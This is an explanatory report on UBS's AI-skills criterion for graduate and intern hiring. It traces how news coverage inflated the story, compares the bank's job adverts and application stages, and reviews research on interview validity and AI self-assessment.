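# The AI skills requirement for new employees at UBS

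## What UBS was reported to require

UBS, the largest bank in Switzerland, asks many applicants for its junior jobs to show that they have used artificial intelligence productively and responsibly. The practice became widely known on 6 September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that the bank had made skill with AI a hiring requirement for junior investment bankers. Within a day, some headlines overstated this as a requirement for everyone the bank hires. The sources show only that AI skill is a criterion for many junior posts, and that one unnamed person said other jobs will follow.

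The AI in question is mostly generative AI, software that produces text, computer code, slides or images in response to requests in ordinary language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. The software learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to build a likely answer. It can summarise a company's annual report in seconds, but it can also misstate the company's debt in a sentence that reads as smoothly as the correct ones.

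AI fluency is the ability to use these tools well at work, which includes judging when their output is wrong. A fluent trainee would check that debt figure against the accounts before it reached a client, and would not paste a client's confidential papers into a public chatbot. UBS itself uses the word in the name of its AI Fluency Pathway, a course for people already on its graduate programme. *UBS und die KI-Pflicht* (2026), by KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, quotes the bank's description of the course content as real use cases, responsible application and sound judgment. KIberblick argues that judgment is the hard part, because anyone can learn to write a request to a chatbot in an afternoon, but learning to spot a plausible wrong answer takes longer. Journalists covering the story also wrote of AI "proficiency", "literacy" and "skills", mostly without defining them, so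 the choice of word is probably not significant.

### UBS and its junior jobs

UBS mainly manages wealthy people's money. In a brochure for British applicants, it calls itself the world's largest wealth manager and names three other divisions: a bank for private and corporate customers, an asset manager and an investment bank. The contents page of UBS's *30 June 2026 Interim Report* (2026) lists a fifth, Non-core and Legacy, which holds business UBS does not want to keep. Much of that business came from Credit Suisse, the failing rival that UBS took over in 2023. UBS expects to finish absorbing Credit Suisse by the end of 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Q3*.

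UBS's workforce is meanwhile shrinking. Ticinonews' *Il personale di UBS continua a calare* (2026) put it at 97,593 full-time equivalents at the end of September 2026, 6,834 fewer than a year earlier. External staff brought the total to 109,990. UBS's *Our workforce in a nutshell* reports that a third of the bank's own employees worked in Switzerland at the end of 2025, and only 18 per cent were under 30.

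The Financial Times story concerned Global Banking, which advises companies on deals such as mergers and helps them raise money, and Global Markets, which trades shares, bonds and other securities for clients. The newspaper called them divisions, but at UBS both are part of a single division, the Investment Bank. One year's graduates and interns there must be a very small share of UBS's workforce of nearly 100,000.

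Investment banks hire junior staff and train them for senior roles. Fortune (2026) quoted an industry observer who called banking "an apprenticeship business", because future senior bankers start as junior analysts. Recruitment usually begins at university. UBS's *What you gain* lists the bank's own steps: a spring programme for students, a summer internship, then the Graduate Talent Program, which lasts 18 to 24 months and moves recent graduates between teams. Banks use the internship to assess candidates, and many graduate places go to former interns.

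UBS recruits early. Its advert for a technology post in Zurich, *2026 Graduate Talent Program*, went online on 10 September 2025. The Financial Times story therefore appeared just as recruitment for 2027 was opening. Retellings that date the requirement "from 2027" make it sound further off than it is, because successful candidates start work in 2027 but many of them encounter the requirement in the autumn of 2026.

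Banks get far more applications than they have places, and they traditionally use a minimum degree grade to narrow the field. In Britain the usual minimum is a 2:1 (upper second-class), the second-highest degree class, which generally requires an average of at least 60 per cent. Students who have not yet graduated must be on track for one. UBS sets its minimum by region. KIberblick found that it asks for a grade of about 4.5 in Switzerland, where 6 is the top grade and 4 is a pass. Applicants in every region need a degree from the past 24 months and no more than two years of full-time work experience.

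Skill with AI is harder to check than a grade because it has no comparable scale. A "requirement" to show it could mean that UBS rejects applications that don't, or only that interviewers ask about it along with other subjects.

### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times article is behind a paywall, so this report relies on other outlets' accounts of it. The fullest English account is FStech's *UBS makes AI proficiency a hiring requirement for junior bankers*. The technology site The Next Web added a good deal of interpretation in *UBS now wants AI skills from its junior bankers, Financial Times reports* and told readers it had not independently verified the story. OODA Loop's *UBS demands new junior bankers show AI proficiency* appears to carry the original headline and opening lines.

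An Arabic and a Chinese account include material that the English ones cut. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published *الذكاء الاصطناعي شرط جديد لتوظيف المصرفيين الشباب في «يو بي إس»* (2026) the same evening. The Chinese account is 赵's *今年应届生和实习生招聘，瑞银提出新要求*, on the financial site Wallstreetcn. Comparing all five accounts makes it fairly clear who made each claim.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
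| AI ability and experience have become important to professional success, and so count as a relevant hiring criterion | UBS, on the record |
| AI literacy complements academic, analytical and interpersonal skills and does not replace them | UBS, on the record |
| Graduates and interns joining Global Banking and Global Markets in 2027 must show how they can use AI to "improve outcomes and efficiency" | Unnamed "people familiar with the matter" |
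| Interviews for these candidates will include questions on AI fluency | One unnamed person |
| The requirement will also apply to other newly advertised jobs across UBS | One unnamed person |
| UBS is among the first big financial institutions to ask this of junior bankers explicitly | The newspaper's own judgement |

The English accounts make UBS's statement sound vaguer than it was. FStech quotes the bank as saying that AI capabilities and experiences "have become an important aspect of future professional success", and ends the sentence there. Al Bayan and the article by 赵 both continue the sentence, saying that AI ability is therefore a relevant criterion in hiring. An Arabic and a Chinese writer are unlikely to have invented the same clause, so it was almost certainly in the newspaper's text.

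The missing clause matters because with it UBS itself confirmed that it considers AI ability when hiring, though it did not name any job, division or year. A "relevant criterion" is also weaker than a condition that every successful candidate must meet. The bank's other sentence, which describes AI literacy as a complement to older skills, does not suggest that a candidate who uses AI well could be hired with a poor degree.

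The newspaper attributed all the specifics to unnamed people. For the central claim, about the 2027 intake in Global Banking and Global Markets, it cited "people" in the plural, which normally means that more than one insider had confirmed it. This claim is also the easiest for an outsider to check, because the phrase about outcomes and efficiency matches a line in UBS's own job adverts. The claims about the interview questions and the extension to other jobs each rest on a single person, and it is unclear from the retellings whether this was the same person.

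The reported extension of the requirement comes closest to supporting a headline about all new employees, but it falls short even at face value. FStech reported that the requirement would extend to "other newly advertised positions across the firm", which could mean all of them or only some. Existing employees can also fill newly advertised jobs, and in 2025 UBS filled almost 60 per cent of eligible roles internally. A requirement attached to adverts would therefore apply to existing staff who wanted to move, but not to a newcomer who took a job advertised before the change. TNW noted that UBS had not said whether the requirement would ever apply to employees who stay in their current jobs.

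The article also mentioned a similar demand at the Spanish bank Santander and a Morgan Stanley forecast of heavy job losses in European banking.

### From "junior bankers" to "all new employees"

The headline that OODA Loop carried was about "new junior bankers", and FStech and TNW also limited their headlines to junior bankers. By 7 September, broader headlines were circulating. The broadest was TechRadar's *Banking giant UBS wants all new employees to have AI skills*, which its own article contradicts. TechRadar reported that the change applies only to graduates and interns applying for the 2027 intake, and that it is unclear whether UBS will extend the requirement to all workers. The unnamed person's claim about other newly advertised jobs would have given the headline some support, but TechRadar left it out.

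The social media summary of heise online's German-language *Bericht* (2026) was just as broad. According to the summary, anyone who wants to work at UBS from 2027 must show that they know how to use AI to improve efficiency. It did not mention graduates, interns or the investment bank. The technology site The Decoder ran a headline calling AI skills "a condition for landing a job" at UBS, which also did not limit the requirement to junior posts.

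The story also became more certain as it was retold. TNW wrote that the same standard would apply to other newly posted roles, without mentioning that this claim came from a single unnamed person. *UBS has made a strong AI governance move*, published by the Corporate Governance Institute, which sells courses in AI governance, described the policy as something UBS had recently announced. The other accounts contain no announcement. A newspaper learned of the change from insiders, and the bank responded with a statement. The institute's article also said the policy essentially makes AI proficiency as important as a degree with high marks, although UBS ranked neither above the other and called academic skills core to its hiring. The summary above the article by 赵 warned that people who cannot use AI will lose even the chance of an interview, but the article itself describes the new questions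 as part of the interview.

Some details appear to have begun as commentary and later been reported as fact. TNW reasoned that a bank that trains its graduates in AI cannot expect them to be experts already, so it must want evidence of use and a willingness to learn. It added that having opened ChatGPT would not be enough. TechRadar reported that UBS had told recruits they must be willing to learn. KIberblick, which lists TNW among its sources, reported that a bare "I use ChatGPT" would expressly not suffice. FStech, Al Bayan and the Wallstreetcn article, which stay closer to the newspaper's text, mention neither a willingness to learn nor ChatGPT. The willingness to learn is a sensible guess about what interviewers would like to hear, but it has no traceable source at UBS. The ChatGPT claim has more support, since FStech reported that the questions would assess how applicants had used AI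 and not simply whether they had experience with it, though this does not go as far as KIberblick's "expressly".

KIberblick, though, mainly aimed to correct the headlines. On 8 September it compared the news reports with UBS's web page for the Graduate Talent Program and found no AI skill among the entry requirements. The only mention of AI it reported there was the AI Fluency Pathway, which comes after hiring. It concluded that AI would come up in the interview and that no advert mentioned it.

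UBS asks for evidence of AI use in many of its adverts for individual jobs. KIberblick had checked only the page that describes the programme as a whole, and it objected to what it took to be an unpublished criterion. Although a weak interview answer only counts against the overall impression, whereas lacking a formal requirement rules an applicant out, KIberblick argued that applicants can at least see a published requirement. They cannot prepare for one that exists only in the interviewer's notes, and people without contacts in the industry are the least likely to hear of it. The argument is good, but it would apply to UBS only if the criterion were unpublished.

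## Which jobs the requirement covers

UBS states its AI requirement as one line in a list of what it wants from a candidate. Its *2027 Summer Internship* advert for Global Banking in London asks for someone who "can evidence how experimental and responsible use of AI can improve outcomes and efficiency". The same line (the AI criterion) appears word for word in UBS adverts for Global Markets, equity research, asset management, finance, human resources and internal audit. It is missing from some adverts for wealth management and apprenticeships, and from several that UBS published early in 2026. The requirement therefore covers more jobs than the Financial Times reported, but far fewer than TechRadar's headline about all new employees suggests.

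### The wording of the AI criterion

In British recruitment, to "evidence" something is to back it up with an example. UBS uses the noun in the same way in its advert for human resources graduates in London. It asks for evidence that applicants can stick with a task or work in a team, and suggests examples such as a fundraising event or a hard exam. An example from the applicant's own studies or work would presumably be enough for AI too. UBS doesn't specify a certificate, a particular tool or a minimum amount of experience.

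UBS is more specific about technical skills than it is in the AI criterion. Its advert for the *2027 Quantitative Trading Internship* (2026) in New York calls for proficiency in modelling and at least one programming language. The AI criterion does not use the word "proficiency", although many headlines about AI at UBS did.

UBS almost certainly wants applicants to write about their own experience, since in most of the adverts it goes on to ask how their achievements match the list. Read strictly, though, the question is only how AI use *can* improve results, so an applicant could answer it with an example from a newspaper article about another bank's chatbot.

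UBS does not explain "experimental" in the adverts, and it is an odd word for a bank to use. It probably means being willing to try AI on a task without knowing whether it will help. That can conflict with being "responsible", for example if an employee tries out a public chatbot on a client's confidential papers.

UBS's AI web page sets out principles on the responsible use of AI and on data ethics, with trust at their centre. Its *2027 Summer Internship* advert, for students who will build AI tools for its asset managers in New York or Chicago, is more practical. There, a "responsible AI mindset" involves security, data quality, human oversight and "grounding", which means tying a model's answers to reliable source material. Most junior bankers will not build such tools, but the same concerns apply to anyone who uses one. UBS's *Guidelines on permitted use* also bans AI help in recruitment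 assessment tasks.

"Outcomes and efficiency" covers both the quality of the work and the effort it takes. A student who uses a chatbot to draft a society newsletter in ten minutes instead of two hours can show a gain in efficiency, but not in outcomes unless the newsletter was also better. Interviewers probably won't separate the two so neatly, but an applicant is safer with an example of both.

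OODA Loop carried a Financial Times passage that quotes only the last part of the line, "improve outcomes and efficiency". Without "experimental and responsible", the requirement sounds more like a productivity test than it is.

### The London advert a year earlier

The best evidence that UBS added a new requirement comes from comparing two adverts for the same London internship. The *2026 Global Banking Summer Internship* advert, which was online in September 2025, a year before the news story, listed five requirements. Applicants had to be in their last or second-to-last year of study and on track for a 2:1. UBS also wanted people who shared its values, thought strategically and communicated well, and were motivated to work under pressure to tight deadlines.

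The advert for 2027 lists the same five criteria, with trivial changes of wording, and adds one on AI, which UBS placed third, directly below the degree grade. The description of the work did not change. In both years, interns value companies, build models for mergers and prepare industry analyses for pitches to clients.

In both adverts, UBS tells applicants that it uses AI "to work smarter and more efficiently". The 2025 advert mentioned AI only as something the bank used, but the advert a year later also required applicants to show that they could use it.

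UBS's *2027 Off-Cycle Internship* advert for Global Banking in London also includes the criterion, but lists it third. Every other advert that includes it lists it last. The difference is probably not significant, though the London version matches the newspaper's remark that the new demand sits alongside the 2:1.

### Adverts with and without the line

The table covers 22 UBS job adverts for the 2027 intake. Each date is the date of the advert copy that contained the text, unless the table gives a closing date.

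| Date in 2026 | Part of UBS | Post | City | AI criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Global Markets, quantitative trading | Summer internship | New York | No |
| 22 January | Global Markets, sales and trading | Summer internship | New York | No (shortened copy) |
| 13 March | Wealth Management | Summer internship | New York and New Jersey | No |
| 5 April | Global Banking, real estate finance | Summer internship | New York | No |
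| Closed 7 April | Global Banking | Graduate programme | Sydney | No (shortened copy) |
| About 21 July, closed 10 August | Wealth Management | Graduate programme | Sydney | No (shortened copy) |
| 26 July | Global Markets | Off-cycle internship | Hong Kong | Yes |
| 31 July | Asset Management | Summer internship | London | Yes |
| 2 August | Global Markets | Apprenticeship | London | No |
| 5 August | Investment Bank, operating office | Apprenticeship | London | No |
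| 6 August | Finance | Summer internship | London | Yes |
| 12 August | Global Banking | Summer internship | Singapore | Yes |
| 19 August | Global Markets | Summer internship | London | Yes |
| 19 August | Technology | Apprenticeship | London | No |
| Closed by 19 August | Global Banking | Summer internship | London | Yes |
| Closed by 19 August | Global Banking | Off-cycle internship | London | Yes |
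| 2 September | Wealth Management | Graduate programme | Zurich | No |
| 3 September | Equity research | Summer internship | London | Yes |
| 3 September | Human Resources | Graduate programme | New York and New Jersey | Yes |
| 4 September | Asset Management, AI team | Summer internship | New York or Chicago | Yes |
| 9 September | Human Resources | Graduate programme | London | Yes |
| 22 September | Internal Audit | Graduate programme | London | Yes |

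These adverts survive mostly as copies on job boards, which sometimes shorten them. An Australian board's copy of UBS's advert for Global Banking summer interns in Sydney leaves out the list of requirements, so that advert is not in the table. For UBS's *2027 Summer Internship* advert in New York sales and trading, the only copy is a job site's condensed version. A job board might drop a line but would have no reason to invent one, so a "yes" in the table is stronger evidence than a "no", especially where the copy is short.

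The text of the two London adverts for Global Banking comes from copies made in November, well after both had closed. UBS could have edited them in between, but an employer has little reason to change an advert after applications close.

The 22 adverts in the table show that the criterion exists in particular parts of the bank. They cannot be used to estimate what share of UBS's junior jobs have it, because half are for London and UBS advertises many more junior jobs than these.

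### When UBS added it

The earliest copy of an advert with the AI criterion is on Indeed's *UBS jobs in Hong Kong*, from 26 July 2026, six weeks before the Financial Times story. The advert is for a year-long internship in Global Markets that starts in January 2027, and applications closed on 6 August. Ten of the twelve adverts with the criterion were published before the story appeared. Students had therefore read the requirement, and presumably responded to it in their applications, before the newspaper reported it, citing people familiar with the matter.

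Applications for the London internships in Global Banking had closed by 19 August, so anyone who first heard of the requirement in September was too late to apply.

None of the five adverts from January to early April has the line, which suggests that UBS introduced it between April and late July. UBS's reference numbers are consistent with this if the bank assigns them in order. The Hong Kong advert is number 340797, and the one for Global Banking interns on Indeed's *UBS jobs* page for Singapore is number 340759. The wealth management internship advertised in New Jersey and New York in March has a much lower number, 331991.

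Time explains the absence of the AI criterion from the early adverts better than place does. Those adverts are all for New York or Sydney, but by early September UBS was asking for AI skills in New York at least, both in its advert for human resources graduates and in the one for the AI internship in New York and Chicago. However, no two adverts in the table come from the same team in the same city before and after the change.

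The timing matters because American banks recruit early. UBS's quantitative trading advert is dated 1 January 2026, about seventeen months before the internship starts; it runs from 7 June to 13 August 2027. In April, UBS's *2027 Summer Internship* advert for real estate finance in New York asked for skill in Excel and PowerPoint but did not mention AI skills. In Sydney, UBS closed applications on 7 April for Global Banking graduates who start around February 2027, and the copy of that advert has no AI criterion either.

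All of these people will join Global Banking or Global Markets in 2027, the group that the Financial Times said must show how they can use AI. Its claim is too broad as a description of the adverts. It could still be true of the interviews, since an interviewer can ask about AI even if the advert didn't mention it.

### Beyond the investment bank

The newspaper's story was about Global Banking and Global Markets, and the adverts confirm the requirement for both. In August, UBS wanted evidence of AI use from Global Markets interns in London, and in early September it wanted the same from interns in equity research, another part of the investment bank.

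The criterion also appears outside the investment bank. The London asset management advert included it by the end of July, and a week later so did the advert for Finance, the department that prepares the bank's accounts and deals with its auditors and tax authorities. Human resources and internal audit, like Finance, are central departments that serve the whole bank. The news reports named none of these parts of the bank.

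The identical wording suggests that UBS wrote the AI criterion centrally and gave it to the teams. The clearest example is the *2027 Graduate Talent Program* advert for internal audit, in which UBS rewrote almost all the usual personal qualities to suit auditors. It dropped "strategic thinker" and asked for someone who explains ideas clearly and adapts when priorities change. Of the standard personal requirements, only the AI criterion kept its exact wording.

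The AI internship in asset management also suggests that UBS includes the requirement as standard. Applicants must be studying computer science or a related subject, and they need to know how large language models work, along with techniques such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. UBS still asks them to show how AI can improve outcomes and efficiency. Anyone who met the other requirements would also meet this one, so this team didn't need it.

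Wealth management, UBS's main business, is the notable exception. None of its three adverts in the table has the criterion. The *2027 Summer Internship* advert for New Jersey and New York dates from March, probably before the criterion existed. The Sydney graduate advert stayed open until 10 August, but UBS may have written it much earlier, and the copy is short.

The lack of an AI requirement in the Zurich advert is harder to explain. The advert was online on 2 September, when the criterion had already been in London adverts for a month. UBS asks for someone who can use "tools and resources" to serve clients efficiently, which might include AI but doesn't mention it, and makes AI training compulsory only after hiring. So this team cares about AI skills but doesn't require applicants to have them.

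However, one team's advert is weak evidence about a whole division. This team is a Zurich desk serving very rich families from Britain and the Nordic countries. It may also have reused an old advert. UBS evidently does reuse text, since its London advert for human resources graduates offers to teach "equity research", which must be left over from another department's advert.

The other group without the criterion is apprentices. In Britain, UBS takes on school leavers for four years, during which they work at the bank and study for a degree. It asks for grades of ABB in A-levels, the exams that English pupils usually take at 18. UBS did not include the AI criterion in its advert for Global Markets apprentices, although it asked Global Markets interns in the same city that month for evidence of AI use. The criterion is also missing from UBS's *Register Your Interest* pages for technology apprentices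 and for the office that runs the investment bank's operations.

On these pages students could only register interest, because applications had not opened yet. The London internships in asset management and finance were at the same stage, on the same job board and in the same few weeks, and both included the AI line, so the early stage does not by itself explain why it was missing here. UBS seems to have kept a separate text for school leavers, but it is unclear whether it left out the AI criterion deliberately. It may have added the criterion when applications opened.

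The headline about "all new employees" may not hold for apprentices. UBS tells applicants on its *UK School Leaver apprenticeships* page that they will be full-time employees. Judging by these adverts, UBS did not ask them for AI skills, but it did ask interns who would stay for ten weeks.

### Requirement or interview topic

KIberblick objected that UBS's own careers page contains no such requirement, and it was right about the page. In a copy from 30 August, UBS wrote that it looks for graduates who are "performance-driven people" and like a challenge, and that they need no degree in finance. That section has nothing about AI. The equivalent section of UBS's general page on summer internships had no AI criterion in June either, although June may have been too early for one to appear.

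KIberblick then wrongly concluded that no advert mentioned AI skills either. It lists the general page and two news articles as sources, but no individual advert. By then the criterion had been in UBS adverts for six weeks, and it was in the advert for human resources graduates in London the day after KIberblick published.

KIberblick may have been closer to the truth for its readers in German-speaking countries, since the only Swiss advert in the table, the Zurich one, doesn't include the line. But one advert is too few to tell what UBS does in Switzerland.

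KIberblick's distinction between a formal requirement and an interview topic is still useful for working out what UBS is asking for. In its account, a formal requirement has four features:

- It is in the advert.
- An applicant who lacks it is out.
- Outsiders can check it, and even go to court over it.
- It applies to every post equally.

The AI criterion has the first feature wherever UBS included it, but it lacks the last because UBS applies the criterion to interns in Global Markets and not to apprentices there.

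The two in the middle are less clear, because UBS's lists mix very different kinds of criteria. A recruiter can check a graduation date or a degree grade in seconds and reject anyone who falls short, but cannot check "is a strategic thinker" that way. Like strategic thinking, the AI criterion has no threshold. But UBS does ask for evidence, and an applicant who has never used AI would have none to give. The AI requirement is best described as a published selection criterion, and UBS has not said whether it would reject an applicant solely for not meeting it.

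KIberblick's complaint about unpublished criteria therefore doesn't apply to London, where all eight intern and graduate adverts in the table include the line about AI skills. It would still apply to jobs whose adverts don't mention AI skills, if interviewers ask about them anyway. The New York internships from early 2026 are the most likely examples.

### Experienced staff

According to one unnamed person in the Financial Times story, the requirement would also apply to other newly advertised jobs at UBS. If that person meant other jobs for students and graduates, UBS had already begun extending it before the story came out, starting with jobs in asset management and finance in London.

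Nothing yet confirms the claim if the person meant jobs for experienced staff, which is how several retellings presented it. UBS has not announced such a change, and the evidence gathered here includes no advert for experienced staff from September to December 2026. Indeed's pages for Hong Kong and Singapore listed such jobs in July and August, including a senior market risk officer and a hedge funds specialist. Those jobs predate the claim, and the pages showed only a line or two of each description, too little to tell whether the criterion was included.

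The copies also don't include the apprentice adverts that UBS published once applications opened. The claim could be tested with a few complete adverts for experienced staff from the autumn of 2026, which would show whether UBS had added the line.

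## How applicants are assessed

UBS includes the AI criterion in many of its job adverts, though not on its general careers pages, and it has not explained how it decides who meets it. None of the selection stages it describes is a test of AI skill. According to the Financial Times, the subject comes up in interviews, and UBS bans applicants from using AI at every stage after the written application. The bank therefore has to judge AI fluency from what applicants tell it. Research on hiring suggests that a detailed example is useful evidence if the interviewer questions it properly, but that an applicant's own opinion of their skill is very weak evidence.

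### From the CV to the final interview

Applicants first fill in an online form and upload a CV. In most regions UBS does not ask for a cover letter, so it wants the CV to cover hobbies and interests as well as grades and jobs, and to explain what the applicant learned from them. Applicants can show AI skills here, perhaps in a line about a dissertation or a student society. According to UBS's *Program-related questions*, applicants in Britain may apply to only one programme there per academic year, while those in Switzerland, the US and Asia-Pacific may make up to three applications.

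UBS then automatically sends out online tests, shortly after the application arrives, and emails applicants who don't meet the formal conditions to tell them so. It is unlikely that anyone has read the CV closely by then, so a good example of using AI on it probably starts to matter only later, when recruiters choose whom to interview.

UBS uses four tests, and the business area determines which ones an applicant takes. In the verbal and numerical tests, applicants draw logical conclusions from complicated texts, tables and charts. In the inductive-logical test, they work out the rule behind a pattern and apply it to new patterns. The Culture Match describes situations at work, and applicants choose the most effective response in line with UBS's principles. UBS's *Get recruitment ready* also lists a coding challenge for some technology jobs. Applicants have seven days to finish and cannot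 retake a test.

The Culture Match is the only one of the four where AI could easily come up, for instance in a scenario about a colleague who wants to paste client data into a chatbot. UBS has not said whether it includes such scenarios.

Applicants who pass the tests, and whom UBS considers a good fit, may get a link to a video interview. They record answers to UBS's questions without an interviewer, at a time that suits them, after as many practice recordings as they like. An anonymous candidate on Glassdoor, who applied in Edinburgh in late 2025, described eight questions, with 30 seconds to prepare and three minutes to answer each. For the last one, the candidate could add anything else. This is one person's account, and it predates the AI criterion. If the format is still the same, an applicant would have three minutes to describe their use of AI, with no follow-up questions.

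The last stage is a series of live interviews, online or in person, in which candidates may meet senior managers. UBS advises them to give examples and tell a story, including the outcome and what they might have done differently. That advice suits a question about AI, because an honest story about using a chatbot usually includes something that went wrong. The bank also tells applicants that its people, not AI, make the decisions.

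### What UBS keeps to itself

FStech did not specify whether the reported questions on AI fluency would come up in the recorded interview, the final interviews or both. This matters because only a live interviewer can follow up on an answer.

UBS has not published the questions or explained how interviewers score the answers. It says AI literacy complements other skills, which suggests that a weak answer alone would not rule out an otherwise strong candidate, but UBS could still require a minimum score. Rejected applicants are unlikely to learn whether a weak answer was the reason, because UBS says it gets too many applications to give detailed feedback.

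UBS has not said who judges applicants' answers. A senior banker who rarely uses AI might be impressed by an ordinary example or miss an obvious problem with it. A fixed scoring guide would help prevent this.

### AI in the application itself

UBS explains its rules for applicants much more clearly than it explains how it assesses them. UBS allows AI help with a CV or cover letter as long as the content genuinely reflects the applicant's skills and experience. Applicants must do the tests alone, and their interview answers must be their own. They may not record or transcribe an interview with AI, or send an avatar in their place. Anyone who breaks the rules risks losing their place in the process or a job offer, and UBS may discipline people who have already started work.

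The bank seems to have tightened its instructions for the tests. UBS now specifies on its careers page that only the applicant should complete them, which it did not do in April 2025. The reason is probably that applicants take the tests at home, where a chatbot could answer many verbal or numerical questions for them.

UBS asks for AI skills but bans AI from its tests because it wants to know whether applicants can reason without help. The ban also means that UBS never sees an applicant use AI. A well-written CV is not proof of AI skills either, because the recruiter cannot tell how much of it a chatbot wrote or how carefully the applicant checked it.

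The rules forbid AI-generated answers in video interviews, but they don't cover practising with a chatbot beforehand. Rehearsing a true story this way is probably acceptable, but reciting one that the chatbot made up is not, even though an interviewer would struggle to spot it.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a student in an investment society has to estimate the value of a packaging company. One common method is to compare it with similar companies. If investors pay about ten times yearly profit for those companies, the packaging company is probably worth about ten times its own profit. The student wants six figures, such as market value, debt and operating profit, for each of 20 companies, which makes 120 figures in total.

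Copying 120 figures out of annual reports by hand takes the student six hours, or three minutes per figure. With a language model, the student needs two hours. Uploading the reports, writing instructions and correcting the table takes one hour, and checking every figure against the reports takes another, at 30 seconds each. The student finds three errors while checking.

One of the three is a half-year profit that the model entered as a full-year profit. The company has a market value of 900 million and made 90 million, so it should be listed at ten times profit, but the table shows a profit of only 45 million, which puts it at twenty. If the other 19 companies are all at ten, this mistake raises the average to 10.5. The packaging company made 50 million, so the student would have overvalued it by 25 million.

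Taking two hours instead of six is evidence of efficiency. The saving of two thirds is a fair figure because the two hours include the checks. A student who stopped at the unchecked table could claim a bigger saving, but the work would be worse.

The student's checks are evidence of responsible use, and so is the choice of published annual reports, which contain nothing confidential. A good interviewer would ask how many of the 120 figures the student checked. If the student checked them all and found three errors, the model got 2.5 per cent wrong and the final table is probably free of errors. Three errors in only 40 checked figures would mean that the remaining 80 probably contain about six more.

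Better outcomes are the hardest part to prove. The three corrections show that the final table is better than the model's draft, but not that it is better than a table made by hand, which could also contain copying mistakes. The student could make that further comparison by showing what they did with the four hours they saved. For example, they might have spent one hour reading the notes to the accounts and found that two of the companies had just sold large divisions, which made their profits useless for comparison. Removing those two would have made the valuation more reliable, and the student had never had time for this when copying by hand.

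KIberblick recommends that applicants give an example with a task, a tool, a result and something that did not work, because the last part shows judgement. An applicant who says "I use ChatGPT most days and it makes me much more productive" names a tool and gives an opinion, but doesn't tell the interviewer what the task was, how long it took before, or whether the applicant has ever noticed a mistake.

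The numbers in the packaging example are made up, and an applicant could make them up just as easily. This casts doubt on TNW's argument that such an answer is harder to rehearse than the usual interview answer about teamwork or leadership. It is hard, however, to rehearse answers to follow-up questions about which three figures were wrong, how the student noticed, and what they changed the next time.

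### How well interviews predict performance

Psychologists judge a selection method by its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 would make the scores useless and 1 would make them perfect predictors, but no common method comes close to 1.

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed decades of research on hiring methods. It ranked structured interviews first, with a validity of 0.42. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and interviewers score the answers against a fixed guide. Unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask what they like, had a validity of 0.19.

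The table compares their estimates with those in an influential 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The match with UBS's stages is approximate.

| Method | Closest stage at UBS | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Recorded interview, if UBS scores it against a guide | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work sample test | Coding challenge for some technology jobs | 0.54 | 0.33 |
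| Test of general mental ability | Verbal, numerical and inductive-logical tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Situational judgement test | Culture Match | None given | 0.26 |
| Unstructured interview | Final interviews, if interviewers choose their own questions | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Going by the squared correlations, differences in structured interview scores are associated with about 18 per cent of the differences in performance, compared with less than 4 per cent for unstructured interviews. A question about AI is therefore much more useful if UBS asks everyone the same one and scores the answers consistently. The recorded interview lends itself to this. The final round may be less structured, as UBS tells candidates to ask questions and "get a conversation going".

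Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stressed in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that the validity of structured interviews varies widely, mostly between 0.18 and 0.66, so a poor one can be no better than an average unstructured interview. The researchers also could not tell whether structured interviews work as well for people without job experience, who are the people UBS hires for its junior programmes.

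Other researchers dispute the new estimates. An employer can only measure the performance of people it hired. If they all interviewed well, their interview scores lie close together, and the correlation between those scores and job performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and traditionally adjust their results upwards to allow for it. Sackett and colleagues argued that the usual adjustment was far too large. In about 80 per cent of the studies, the people tested were existing employees. The employer had almost never chosen them with the method under study, so hiring had not narrowed the range of their scores.

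*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* argues that most of the new estimates are essentially unadjusted, which would make them too low. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett's group agreed that adjusting is right in principle when the necessary information is available. The dispute affects the size of the numbers more than the practical advice, since structured interviews outperform unstructured ones in both the old and new estimates.

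A more recent analysis, *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025), examined how well interviews measure particular qualities as well as overall performance. A trade site's summary of the work, Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), reported that interviews explain 9 per cent of the variation in performance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.3, and that both kinds of interview were poor at predicting specific skills. An interview question about AI may therefore be a poor test of AI fluency, which is a specific skill, especially as the interviewer may have only one answer to judge it by.

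None of these figures comes from interviews about AI. UBS could produce its own figures by scoring its 2027 intake's answers to interview questions about AI and comparing the scores with performance reviews a year or two later. Range restriction would limit the comparison, since the people with the worst answers may not have been hired, but even a rough result would be better than the present guesswork.

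### Whether people can judge their own AI skill

Recent studies suggest that asking applicants to rate their own AI skills from one to five would be close to useless.

Verí (2026, *Beyond AI Literacy*) pooled three studies in which the same people completed a self-rating questionnaire and a test with right and wrong answers. The average correlation was 0.055, so people who rated themselves highly did hardly any better on the test. The correlations in the individual studies were 0.21 among 120 German-speaking adults, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. All three studies come from one research programme, and the largest contains a statistical inconsistency that Verí could not resolve. The exact average is therefore uncertain, but none of the three correlations is nearly high enough for an employer to replace a test with self-ratings.

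Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Taiwan. For *How to Assess AI Literacy*, they asked 288 current and trainee teachers to rate statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks" and to answer 25 multiple-choice questions. The self-ratings correlated only weakly with the test scores, at 0.07 to 0.24 depending on the skills compared. Some teachers overestimated their skills and others underestimated them, so an employer could not correct for this by lowering every applicant's self-rating by the same amount.

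More confident people can even perform worse. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) describes an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. The group that had AI support but no feedback from a lecturer scored lowest of the four groups and was the most confident.

Knowledge tests measure only part of AI fluency, so it matters whether self-ratings predict how people use the tools. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' self-ratings did not predict how well they managed their use of AI in a science task or the quality of their final work. The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from the lack of a link.

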